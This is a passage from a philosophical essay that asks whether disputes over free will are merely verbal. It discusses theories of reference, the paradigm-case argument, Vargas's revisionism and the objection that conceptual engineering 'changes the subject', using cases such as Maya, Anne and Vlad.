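In the lecture, van Inwagen compares disputes between such speakers to a quarrel about realism. Philomena says realism is the doctrine that universals exist, so that there is redness as well as the various red things. Philocles says it is the doctrine that there are objective truths that don't depend on minds or cultures. A third philosopher interrupts to say they are both wrong, because realism is the doctrine that a material world exists outside the mind. Each of them has correctly described a doctrine called realism, so they have nothing to argue about. Van Inwagen thinks philosophers who argue about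 what free will really is are doing the same thing.

Some of the disputes in the previous sections are partly about words. Sapolsky and Balaguer agree that people have Hume's kind of freedom and lack Sapolsky's. So their disagreement over whether Sapolsky has shown that there is no free will is partly verbal, but they also disagree about whether Sapolsky's kind of freedom matters.

Such speakers do nothing wrong by using separate names. Someone who announces that by "libertarian free will" he means L-freedom has said something clear, and van Inwagen's objection that there is only one thing to name doesn't apply to him. But he makes a mistake if he then assumes that Lewis must be defending "compatibilist free will". Lewis claimed that Maya was able to decline in the ordinary sense, not in a sense he had stipulated, so if he was wrong, he was wrong about ability. To tell whether a compatibilist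 has changed the subject, we therefore have to find out what she is claiming, and labels of this kind make that harder.

Dennett has called the popular idea of free will "bonkers" and offers one he thinks is better. Van Inwagen compares him to someone who tells an explorer that there is no magical fountain of youth, but that fortunately the fountain of youth exists, because it is a regimen of diet and exercise. According to van Inwagen, what Dennett offers shares only a name with what people are supposed to have wanted.

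The comparison with the fountain of youth isn't quite fair to Dennett. Diet and exercise do some of what the explorer hoped the fountain would do, and Dennett claims his kind of free will does a large part of what people wanted from the other kind, since he thinks it justifies praise, blame and punishment. Chalmers recommends discussing this sort of claim. He would ask what people want free will to do, and then what can do it, instead of asking what free will is. If Dennett is right about punishment, the two ideas share more than a name. If he is wrong, his mistake is about punishment, and choosing another name wouldn't correct it.

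### Can a dispute about desert be verbal?

Balaguer treats "deserves" and "responsible" in the same way as "free". This challenges the clearest sign that Clara and Ian were not just arguing about words, which was their disagreement about whether Maya deserves her father's anger. He distinguishes Hume-responsibility, which requires only Hume's kind of freedom, from libertarian-responsibility, which requires L-freedom. He says that if we knew people had the first and lacked the second, we would know all there was to know about people, and if we still wondered whether they were morally responsible, we would only be wondering what moral responsibility is. He suspects that our ordinary idea of it is too confused to settle that question.

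An obvious reply is to ask which kind of responsibility makes it *fair* to blame someone. Balaguer answers that each kind presumably brings its own kind of fairness, and that asking which of these is real fairness could only be asking what "fair" ordinarily means.

The trouble with this answer is that it applies to every moral question. Chalmers considers a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, arguing about when an action is right. If we bar the word "right" and give them "right₁" and "right₂" instead, they will still disagree about which kind of action people ought to perform. If we bar "ought" too, they may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they would still have one, but couldn't express it because "ought" stands for an idea so basic that nobody can explain it in simpler terms. He calls such disputes bedrock disputes and warns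 that they are rare. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, for example, can't show that their dispute is about more than words just by declaring that "planet" is bedrock.

This is more plausible for "ought" than for "deserves", which people use in several ways. Some compatibilists who say that a thief deserves prison may mean only that he broke a rule that prescribes prison and that everyone is better off having. If Clara means this, Ian may agree once she says it without the word "deserves". So some disputes about desert are only about words.

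To see whether Clara and Ian's dispute is only about words, suppose a judge has to sentence the thief and asks them for advice. The judge knows that one year in prison would protect the public and deter other thieves as well as three would. Clara says the thief deserves three years and the judge ought to impose them. Ian says the last two would be pointless cruelty to a man whose crime the past had made inevitable. We can give the judge Balaguer's full list of names and tell her that the thief is Hume-responsible but not libertarian-responsible. She will then know everything about how he came to steal, but she will still have to choose between one year and three.

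Balaguer could accept this if he claimed only his main conclusion, that the answer would tell us nothing about how people make decisions. But that conclusion doesn't imply that the judge's question is about the meaning of a word. Even philosophers who deny that there are any facts about what people ought to do can say that Clara and Ian disagree. C. L. Stevenson, one of these philosophers, called this disagreement in attitude. Clara wants the judge to keep the thief in prison for three years and Ian wants her to let him out after one, so they can't both get what they want, whatever words they agree to use.

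## If our idea of free will is partly wrong, may we keep the word?

Clara and Ian can argue about the thief without the phrase "free will", but most people will go on using it, and some of what they believe about free will may be false. Suppose Coyne and Harris are right that ordinary speakers think of a free choice as one that the past and the laws of nature leave open, which the surveys neither establish nor rule out. Suppose also that scientists one day prove that the past and the laws settle every choice. Harris would say that free will does not exist, while Dennett would say that it does and that people had been wrong about what it is like. They could agree about everything that happened in Maya's brain when she took the job, and about what ordinary people had believed, and still disagree about whether a phrase can refer to something real when part of what people believe about it is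 false.

### Descriptions and examples

On one theory, a word stands for whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. People who feared witches thought a witch was someone who had made a pact with the Devil. Nobody has ever made such a pact, so there are no witches. If the description that goes with "free will" includes making choices that the past does not settle, and nobody makes such choices, then by the same reasoning there is no free will.

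Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s and 1970s that many words don't work like this. Somebody introduces a word by pointing to examples, and from then on it stands for everything of the same kind, however badly people misunderstand that kind. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that has all the familiar properties of water but isn't H2O. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), the usual view among philosophers of language has been that this liquid is not water, though it fits the description ordinary speakers have in mind. Putnam also imagined that all cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars, a story that McCormick (2022) applies to a cat called Butters in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*. Putnam would advise us to change our idea of cats rather than conclude that there are none.

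Mark Heller suggested in 1996 that "free action" might be a term of this sort. Its examples would be ordinary choices such as Maya's, and people would have to discover what these choices have in common, as chemists discovered what water is. If the past settled all of them, then a choice can be settled by the past and still be free, and people were mistaken to think otherwise.

Compatibilists have a good precedent in the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Conscious Entities (2014), a philosophy of mind blog, takes up this comparison from another blogger. When physicists learned to split atoms, they kept the word and gave up the belief that atoms were indivisible, rather than announcing that these things had never been atoms.

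Either theory can account for both the witches and the atoms. A description can fit well enough without fitting perfectly. Atoms are tiny and make up ordinary matter, so they still fitted much of what people had believed about them after somebody split one. And examples do not guarantee that a word stands for anything real. Witch-hunters could point to particular women as examples. If "witch" had simply meant whatever those women were, witches would exist, and some would be village healers, but hardly anybody accepts that. On either theory, people have to decide how wrong their beliefs can be before a word no longer applies.

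### Learning the word from examples

In 1955 the English philosopher Antony Flew defended compatibilism with what philosophers call the paradigm-case argument. *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will* (Turner 2013) explains that many philosophers then thought people learn a word either from a definition or from examples. Flew denied that "free" could be defined in simpler words, so people had to learn it from examples. A typical example was a man who marries the woman he wants to marry, with nobody pressing him to. If such cases give the word its meaning, then such men act freely, whatever physicists discover about them. And since a learner can't tell by looking whether the past settled the man's choice, it seemed to follow that this makes no difference to whether the word applies.

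Van Inwagen replied in 1983 with a story about Martians who put a tiny device into every baby's brain and use it to control the person's every thought and action for life. By Flew's reasoning, the bridegroom would still be acting freely, because he is one of the cases that gave the word its meaning. But anyone who found out about the Martians would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely. So Flew's reasoning must be flawed, and most philosophers thought that van Inwagen had refuted it. Russell Daw and Torin Alter later made the same objection to Heller.

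Turner thinks they gave up too early. He replaces Flew's theory of how people learn words, which philosophers have abandoned, with a thought experiment about an ideal interpreter. She knows everything about how a community behaves and uses its words, except what the words mean. She must assign meanings that make the speakers as truthful, rational and understandable as possible. The speakers confidently call many actions free, so she has a strong reason to give "free" a meaning that applies to those actions, even if their world is deterministic.

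She also hears some people say that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. But others deny this, and she can't make both groups right. Turner thinks she should in any case give a few philosophers' theories less weight than a great many confident everyday judgements.

To deal with the Martians, Turner considers the word "solid". Most people would agree that a solid thing has no empty space in it. On the familiar picture of physics, a brick is mostly empty space, yet few people conclude that bricks aren't solid. But if every brick were a thin shell around a vacuum, and a demon covered the cut with a new surface whenever somebody cut one open, anyone who discovered this would say that bricks had never been solid. In a real brick, the forces between the particles make the empty space behave much as people expected filled space to behave. In a hollow brick, too little of what they believed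 would be true. The interpreter therefore has to weigh the examples against people's beliefs about them, and sometimes the beliefs outweigh the examples.

Turner thinks they would win in the Martian case but not in the case of determinism. People developed the idea of a free action to tell, in dealing with one another, whether somebody had been coerced or manipulated, or was unable to respond to reasons. They had no use for information about particles. So an action under Martian control is too far from what they had in mind, but an ordinary determined action may not be. Turner even allows that the ordinary idea conflicts with determinism at some point. Perhaps people think that nobody acts freely unless she had a choice about everything that entailed her action, as the Consequence Argument seems to require. The interpreter can overrule this belief if it isn't too central.

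This conclusion is narrower than compatibilism. Turner claims only that discovering that determinism is true would not give us reason to think that nobody is free. If our world is in fact indeterministic, the interpreter may give "free" a meaning that excludes determined actions. This is close to Latham's suggestion that the ordinary idea of free will is conditional.

Pereboom will say that manipulation and determinism don't differ in any way that matters, so the interpreter should treat them alike. Turner answers that the interpreter has a reason to distinguish them, because the idea of freedom developed to deal with manipulators, not determinism. That is a plausible account of what the word would come to mean. But it doesn't show that it is fair to blame the ordinary Plum and excuse the programmed one, so a compatibilist could be right about the word and still need an answer to Pereboom.

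Turner also considers a more dangerous objection. People used to say confidently that whales were fish, but when they learned more biology, they said they had been wrong. The interpreter should respect such retractions, so she should not interpret words in a way that makes every confident use true. If people who learned that determinism is true would likewise retract their claims that someone acted freely, she has a reason to say that nobody acts freely.

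Whether they would is an empirical question. Turner points out that somebody who thinks free will requires indeterminism might give up that belief before giving up free will, and van Inwagen has said that he would. Turner also relied on the early surveys, in which most people called Jeremy free. But later experiments suggest that few of the people surveyed had fully accepted the determinism in the story, so their answers don't tell us much about what they would say if they believed their own actions were determined.

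### Atlantis, immortality and God

Dennett compared free will to the sun, which did not cease to exist when people learned that it doesn't go round the earth. Harris replied that free will instead resembles the false belief that the sun goes round the earth, which people gave up. He compared the sun to thoughts, efforts and reasoning, whose existence he has never denied. Dennett thinks the phrase "free will" names a kind of control about which people have some false beliefs, whereas Harris thinks it names one of those false beliefs.

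Harris's comparison with Atlantis is meant to show why this matters. Sicily is a large island with an interesting history, and someone might argue that it fits most of what people have said about Atlantis. But Atlantis fascinates people because an advanced civilisation vanished under the sea, and Sicily is still there. Similarly, Harris thinks people care about free will because it makes an evildoer the ultimate cause of the evil, so that hating him is justified, whereas nothing in Dennett's account of control makes it rational to hate anyone.

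The comparison is good on this point, but in another respect it assumes what Harris has to prove. We know Atlantis only from a description in Plato. If archaeologists traced his story to a real island ruined by a volcano, many people would probably say that they had found Atlantis and that Plato had exaggerated. But people point to examples of free choices every day, as when they contrast Maya's ordinary evening with the evening of the threat. A critic can say that these examples lack something people thought they had, but not that people had never come across anything of the sort.

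Immortality is like Atlantis in this respect. In *Two disparate views of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), Coyne imagines philosophers who dislike the thought of death, so they redefine "immortality" as living on in other people's memories. They then announce that we are immortal after all, and that this is the only kind of immortality worth wanting. Coyne prefers Woody Allen's remark that he wanted to achieve immortality through not dying. The new definition fails because it leaves out the one thing people wanted from immortality. Compatibilists have to show that their definitions of free will leave out less.

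Coyne's other comparison is sharper. In *Questions for compatibilists* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), he imagines that everybody thinks a bachelor may have several lovers and a married man may not. Then a philosopher redefines "bachelor" to include married men who seldom have sex with their wives, and these men feel free to look for lovers. This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, because it extends the permission to new people along with the word. But bachelors were presumably allowed several lovers because they have no wives to betray, and the neglected husbands still have wives.

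The term "free will" also carries a permission, because people think they may blame someone who acted of his own free will. If blame is justified because the wrongdoer understood the reasons against the act and could respond to them, then the compatibilist's definition keeps that justification along with the word. If blame is justified only when the past left the choice open, she has done the same as Coyne's philosopher. Coyne's comparison therefore works only for someone who already thinks that blame requires an open choice.

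Kip Werking compared belief in free will with belief in God. Some people say they believe in God but mean the order of nature, as Spinoza more or less did. This won't reassure a woman who has been praying for her sick child, because the order of nature doesn't hear prayers. If she learned instead that God has no beard, she would go on praying. We can see the difference without a theory of reference. Whether indeterminism is more like the beard or more like the hearing of prayers depends on what a person uses the idea of free will for. A judge deciding whether Maya's signature is valid doesn't need indeterminism, but William James did, because he wanted the future to contain something new.

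Dennett thinks scientists correct ordinary ideas in this way all the time. What most people believe about the mind is full of errors, and when psychologists talk about beliefs or attention they use "cleaned-up, demystified substitutes for the folk concepts". Colours are real even though atoms have none. He therefore says critics should attack the improved idea of free will and not complain that it differs from the popular one. That is fair to ask of anyone who wants to show that the improved idea is useless. But some people have asked whether the popular idea is true of them, and Dennett agrees with Harris that it isn't.

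One of Coyne's readers asked how people should talk once they had all stopped believing in a ghost in the machine. They would still need to distinguish a woman who signs a document willingly from one who signs it in fear. Harris keeps the distinction between voluntary and involuntary actions and could use those words for it, so nobody has to keep the phrase "free will". Whether to keep it is partly a practical question.

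### Strawson is right and Vargas is right

Shaun Nichols thinks that both theories of reference are correct, each for some uses of a word. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), argue from experiments that the name of a natural kind sometimes works by description and sometimes by examples, depending on the conversation. Tobia, Newman and Knobe also found that people use two sets of criteria to decide whether a liquid that only looks like water is water. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* concludes that some terms work by description, some by examples, and some by both.

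Nichols applied the idea to free will in *Bound* (2015). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the problem of free will comes from two natural ways of thinking. People feel compelled to find a cause for everything that happens, but they do not think of their own decisions this way. According to McCormick, Nichols thinks people believe their decisions are undetermined because they assume they would notice if something determined them. This assumption is unjustified, so he grants that the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious mistake.

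Nichols does not conclude that there is no free will. When Galen Strawson says "Free will doesn't exist", we should take him to mean that nothing fits the description, and then he is right. When the American philosopher Manuel Vargas says in effect that free will isn't what we thought, we should take him to be talking about the examples, because otherwise his claim would be false. On that reading he is right too. Nichols adds that when people are free to choose how to use the term, their practical interests may decide the choice.

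This would explain why the dispute is so hard to end. By Chalmers's test, the dispute would be verbal unless the two sides also disagreed about something else, and they usually do, most often about blame.

### What did the first speakers point to?

Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, accepts nearly all of Nichols's assumptions but argues that there is no free will, whether a description or examples fix the term's meaning. If a description does, this follows at once. If examples do, we have to ask what people pointed to when they introduced the term, since nobody can point at free will as they could at a whale. Caruso, a free-will sceptic, thinks the most likely answer is the experience of acting freely. He and Nichols both think that this is an experience of choosing in an undetermined way, and that it is an illusion, so the first speakers were pointing at nothing.

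Caruso asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as well as we do but never feel that they are the ones acting. They experience everything they do the way patients with anarchic hand syndrome experience the movements of a hand that seems to act by itself. He says such people would probably never have come up with the idea of free will. He thinks the idea is less likely to be based on responsiveness to reasons, which is too narrow to be what people had in mind long before there was any science, or on customs of blame and punishment, which vary too much. In some societies, for example, people think it right to kill a murderer's innocent relative.

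Caruso may well be right that nobody would have had the idea without the experience, but what draws our attention to a thing need not be what we name. A child who learns the word "star" while thinking that stars are lamps is still talking about stars. McCormick makes a related objection: if examples fix what a word stands for, speakers' ideas about the examples are not supposed to matter, only whether the examples have enough in common. Caruso brings back a description by insisting that people meant a specifically undetermined kind of choice.

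Suppose he is still right, and the first attempt to name free will failed. McCormick points out that people can try again. If nobody has the power the first speakers had in mind, but people have something very similar that they need to talk about, they may give it the old name. Oisín Deery disagrees with Caruso about the experience itself. He thinks we do experience our choices as undetermined, and that this experience is accurate. *Preserving preservationism (about free will)* also addresses how the experience affects what the term stands for.

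The history of the term doesn't fit any of these stories very well. If Frede is right, the term began with Epictetus's theory rather than with somebody pointing to a choice or a feeling, and hardly anybody satisfied the description that came with it. People later applied the term to each other without much regard for that description. What it stands for now depends more on those later uses than on what it first stood for.

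### Anne and Vlad

McCormick thinks we should go further than Nichols. Imagine that Anne, who knows a great deal about herbs, lives in a town that burns witches. Her friend says there are no witches, because nobody fits the description of one. A scholar who wants to learn about medicine says there are witches and Anne is one, meaning only that she is a traditional healer. On Nichols's view they may both be speaking truly, but the scholar's remark could get Anne killed. McCormick concludes that when a lot is at stake, everybody should use the word in the way that serves the more important concern. In Anne's town that is the friend's way, and the scholar can call Anne a healer.

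McCormick argues that for free will, the more important concern favours keeping the word. People who deny that there is free will mostly worry about harming wrongdoers who don't deserve it, while people who want to keep it care more about the victims. In McCormick's example, an autocrat called Vlad has invaded a neighbouring country and ordered his troops to bomb hospitals and assault civilians. His soldiers attacked a woman called Yulia, and her child died in an air strike. At his trial, she says that he gave the orders freely and is to blame. His lawyers answer that he didn't choose his genes or his upbringing and that nobody has free will. The tribunal can't accept both claims, and McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia, because letting Vlad go unpunished would insult her further.

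Few people will want the tribunal to tell Yulia that nobody is to blame. But McCormick concedes that Vlad may not deserve to suffer in the basic sense, and argues that protecting victims matters more. Somebody who accepts this has a reason to punish Vlad whether or not he has free will. His lawyers could also stop using the phrase and say simply that he doesn't deserve to suffer. The tribunal would then face the same choice as before. (Sceptics don't propose to release him. Pereboom and Caruso think that a state may lock up dangerous people for the same reason that it may quarantine people with an infectious disease.)

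Anne's story can also support the sceptic. The scholar's remark was dangerous because the townspeople would infer from it that Anne had a pact with the Devil. If most people infer from "Vlad acted of his own free will" that he deserves to suffer, and this is false, then the phrase is misleading in a similar way. McCormick can answer that the harm is much smaller, and that denying free will in front of Yulia also misleads people, since they may infer that Vlad did nothing wrong. Both dangers are real, but their size depends on what hearers would infer, which we can't learn from a theory of reference.

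### What people think and what they should think

Vargas separates two questions that philosophers tend to treat as one: what people think free will is, and what they should think it is. A good answer to the first should fit surveys and ordinary speech, while a good answer to the second has to fit the facts about human beings and give people an idea worth using. Vargas thinks the two answers differ. He agrees with libertarians that many people believe in undetermined choice, but he thinks they should give up that belief and keep believing in free will. This view is called revisionism.

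Sceptics often argue that people think free will requires undetermined choices, that nobody makes such choices, and that free will therefore doesn't exist. Vargas objects to the last step because people's present idea of free will may be a poor guide to what it is. Even if that idea settles what the phrase means today, he sees no reason why people couldn't change the meaning and use the phrase for whatever abilities best serve the purposes they need it for.

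For Vargas, the main purpose of the idea of free will is holding people responsible. In *Building Better Beings* (2013) he argues that praise and blame are justified because over time they make people better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. On this view, the free will that matters is the ability to notice and respond to such reasons, much as in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. But Vargas doesn't have to claim that people meant this all along.

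A revisionist can hold one of two views. The first is that "free will" has always referred to this ability, and people merely had false beliefs about it, as they did about atoms. The second, which Vargas calls denotational revisionism, is that the term referred to nothing and people should now give it something to refer to, as in McCormick's second attempt at naming. Someone who holds the second view admits that the sceptic was right until now.

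Harris and Coyne mainly complain about misreporting what people mean, and revisionists can't be guilty of that. But revisionists must show that the new idea serves enough of the old one's purposes. Pereboom could agree with nearly everything Vargas says about the benefits of blame and still deny that anybody deserves it in the basic sense. A libertarian such as Kane would point out that people wanted free will partly so that they could help make themselves what they are. Vargas has dropped this purpose, though he may be right to do so.

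### A textbook for the broken-hearted

Carnap's method of explication, as Thomasson explains, was meant to make inexact ideas precise enough to work well in scientific theories. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that it was no use for solving philosophical problems. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Philosophers are puzzled by the ideas that people use outside science, and Strawson said that giving them a more exact idea instead is "to change the subject".

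The objection now troubles philosophers who do conceptual engineering, the work of assessing and improving ideas. Belleri (2024) examines three of their replies in *'You're changing the subject'*.

- Herman Cappelen says that people can talk about the same topic even if they mean slightly different things. If one person says that Charles is old, meaning old for a golfer, and another says it meaning old for a king, a third can report that they both said that Charles is old.
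- Others say that the subject stays the same as long as the idea keeps its function. The idea of marriage still picks out unions in which two adults take on duties towards each other, though it now includes couples of the same sex.
- Sarah Sawyer says that "marriage" has stood for the same social institution throughout, and that only people's beliefs about it have changed. This is the theory of examples again.

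Belleri thinks all three replies fail for the same reason. We can describe a subject of conversation loosely or strictly. Suppose a conservative and a progressive both say that John and Mary are married. On a loose description they are talking about the same thing, but on a strict one they are not, because only the progressive means a kind of union that two men could also enter. Neither description is wrong, so whenever a reformer shows that the subject is loosely the same, the critic can answer that it is strictly different, and they can go on like this forever. Belleri concludes that the objection is unfair as it stands, because critics don't say which sense they mean. Saying so would make the discussion fairer, though the two sides might still disagree about which sense matters.

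Vargas and Kane have the same subject in the loose sense that both discuss the control that makes people responsible, but strictly their subjects differ. Belleri mentions free will as an example in a note. Someone may feel that an idea of free will that allows people in a deterministic world to have it has lost what mattered, the ability to do otherwise. Vargas would say that it has kept what mattered. They can discuss this without settling whether anyone has changed the subject.

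Belleri accepts that changing ideas causes practical problems. People may misunderstand one another or have disputes that are only verbal, and an inquiry that began with the old idea may break off. She recommends paying closer attention to differences in what people mean. She adds that a change of subject may sometimes even be good.

A revisionist still has more to answer. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) identifies a deeper worry behind Strawson's, which is that "even if you are not changing the subject", you have still not solved the original problem. For example, suppose everybody agrees that "free will" means, and has always meant, the ability to respond to moral reasons. Someone who wondered whether the past had already settled everything he would ever do could still wonder about it. The paper responds to this worry and uses the same response to answer Strawson.

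### Revising openly

These cases suggest that an honest reviser would, to begin with, announce the change. McCormick says that changing the subject is most troubling when people pretend that everybody is still talking about the same thing. Vargas and Yudkowsky both announce their revisions. This requirement doesn't apply to a compatibilist like Lewis, who isn't proposing a new meaning.

The new idea should also serve the purpose that made the old one important. Living on in people's memories fails this test, and so does the bachelor with a wife. Conscious Entities suggests that free will passes easily, because in everyday life people only wanted to choose without a knife at their throat. This is true of contracts, but people who ask whether a murderer deserves to suffer want more. A revisionist therefore has to say which of the old uses she is keeping. She may tell us to go on distinguishing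 Maya's ordinary evening from the evening of the threat, but to stop hating people as if they had created themselves. It would be dishonest to justify keeping the hatred by pointing out that we still use the same word.

Finally, people should still be able to ask the old question and get an answer. Physicists kept the word "atom", but they still ask whether matter has indivisible parts, now about what they call elementary particles. A revisionist can likewise put the old question in other words, as James and van Inwagen did. If Maya's father asks whether she could have stayed, with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were, a revisionist who accepts determinism should say no. The revisionist can then explain why she thinks he may still reproach Maya for breaking her promise.
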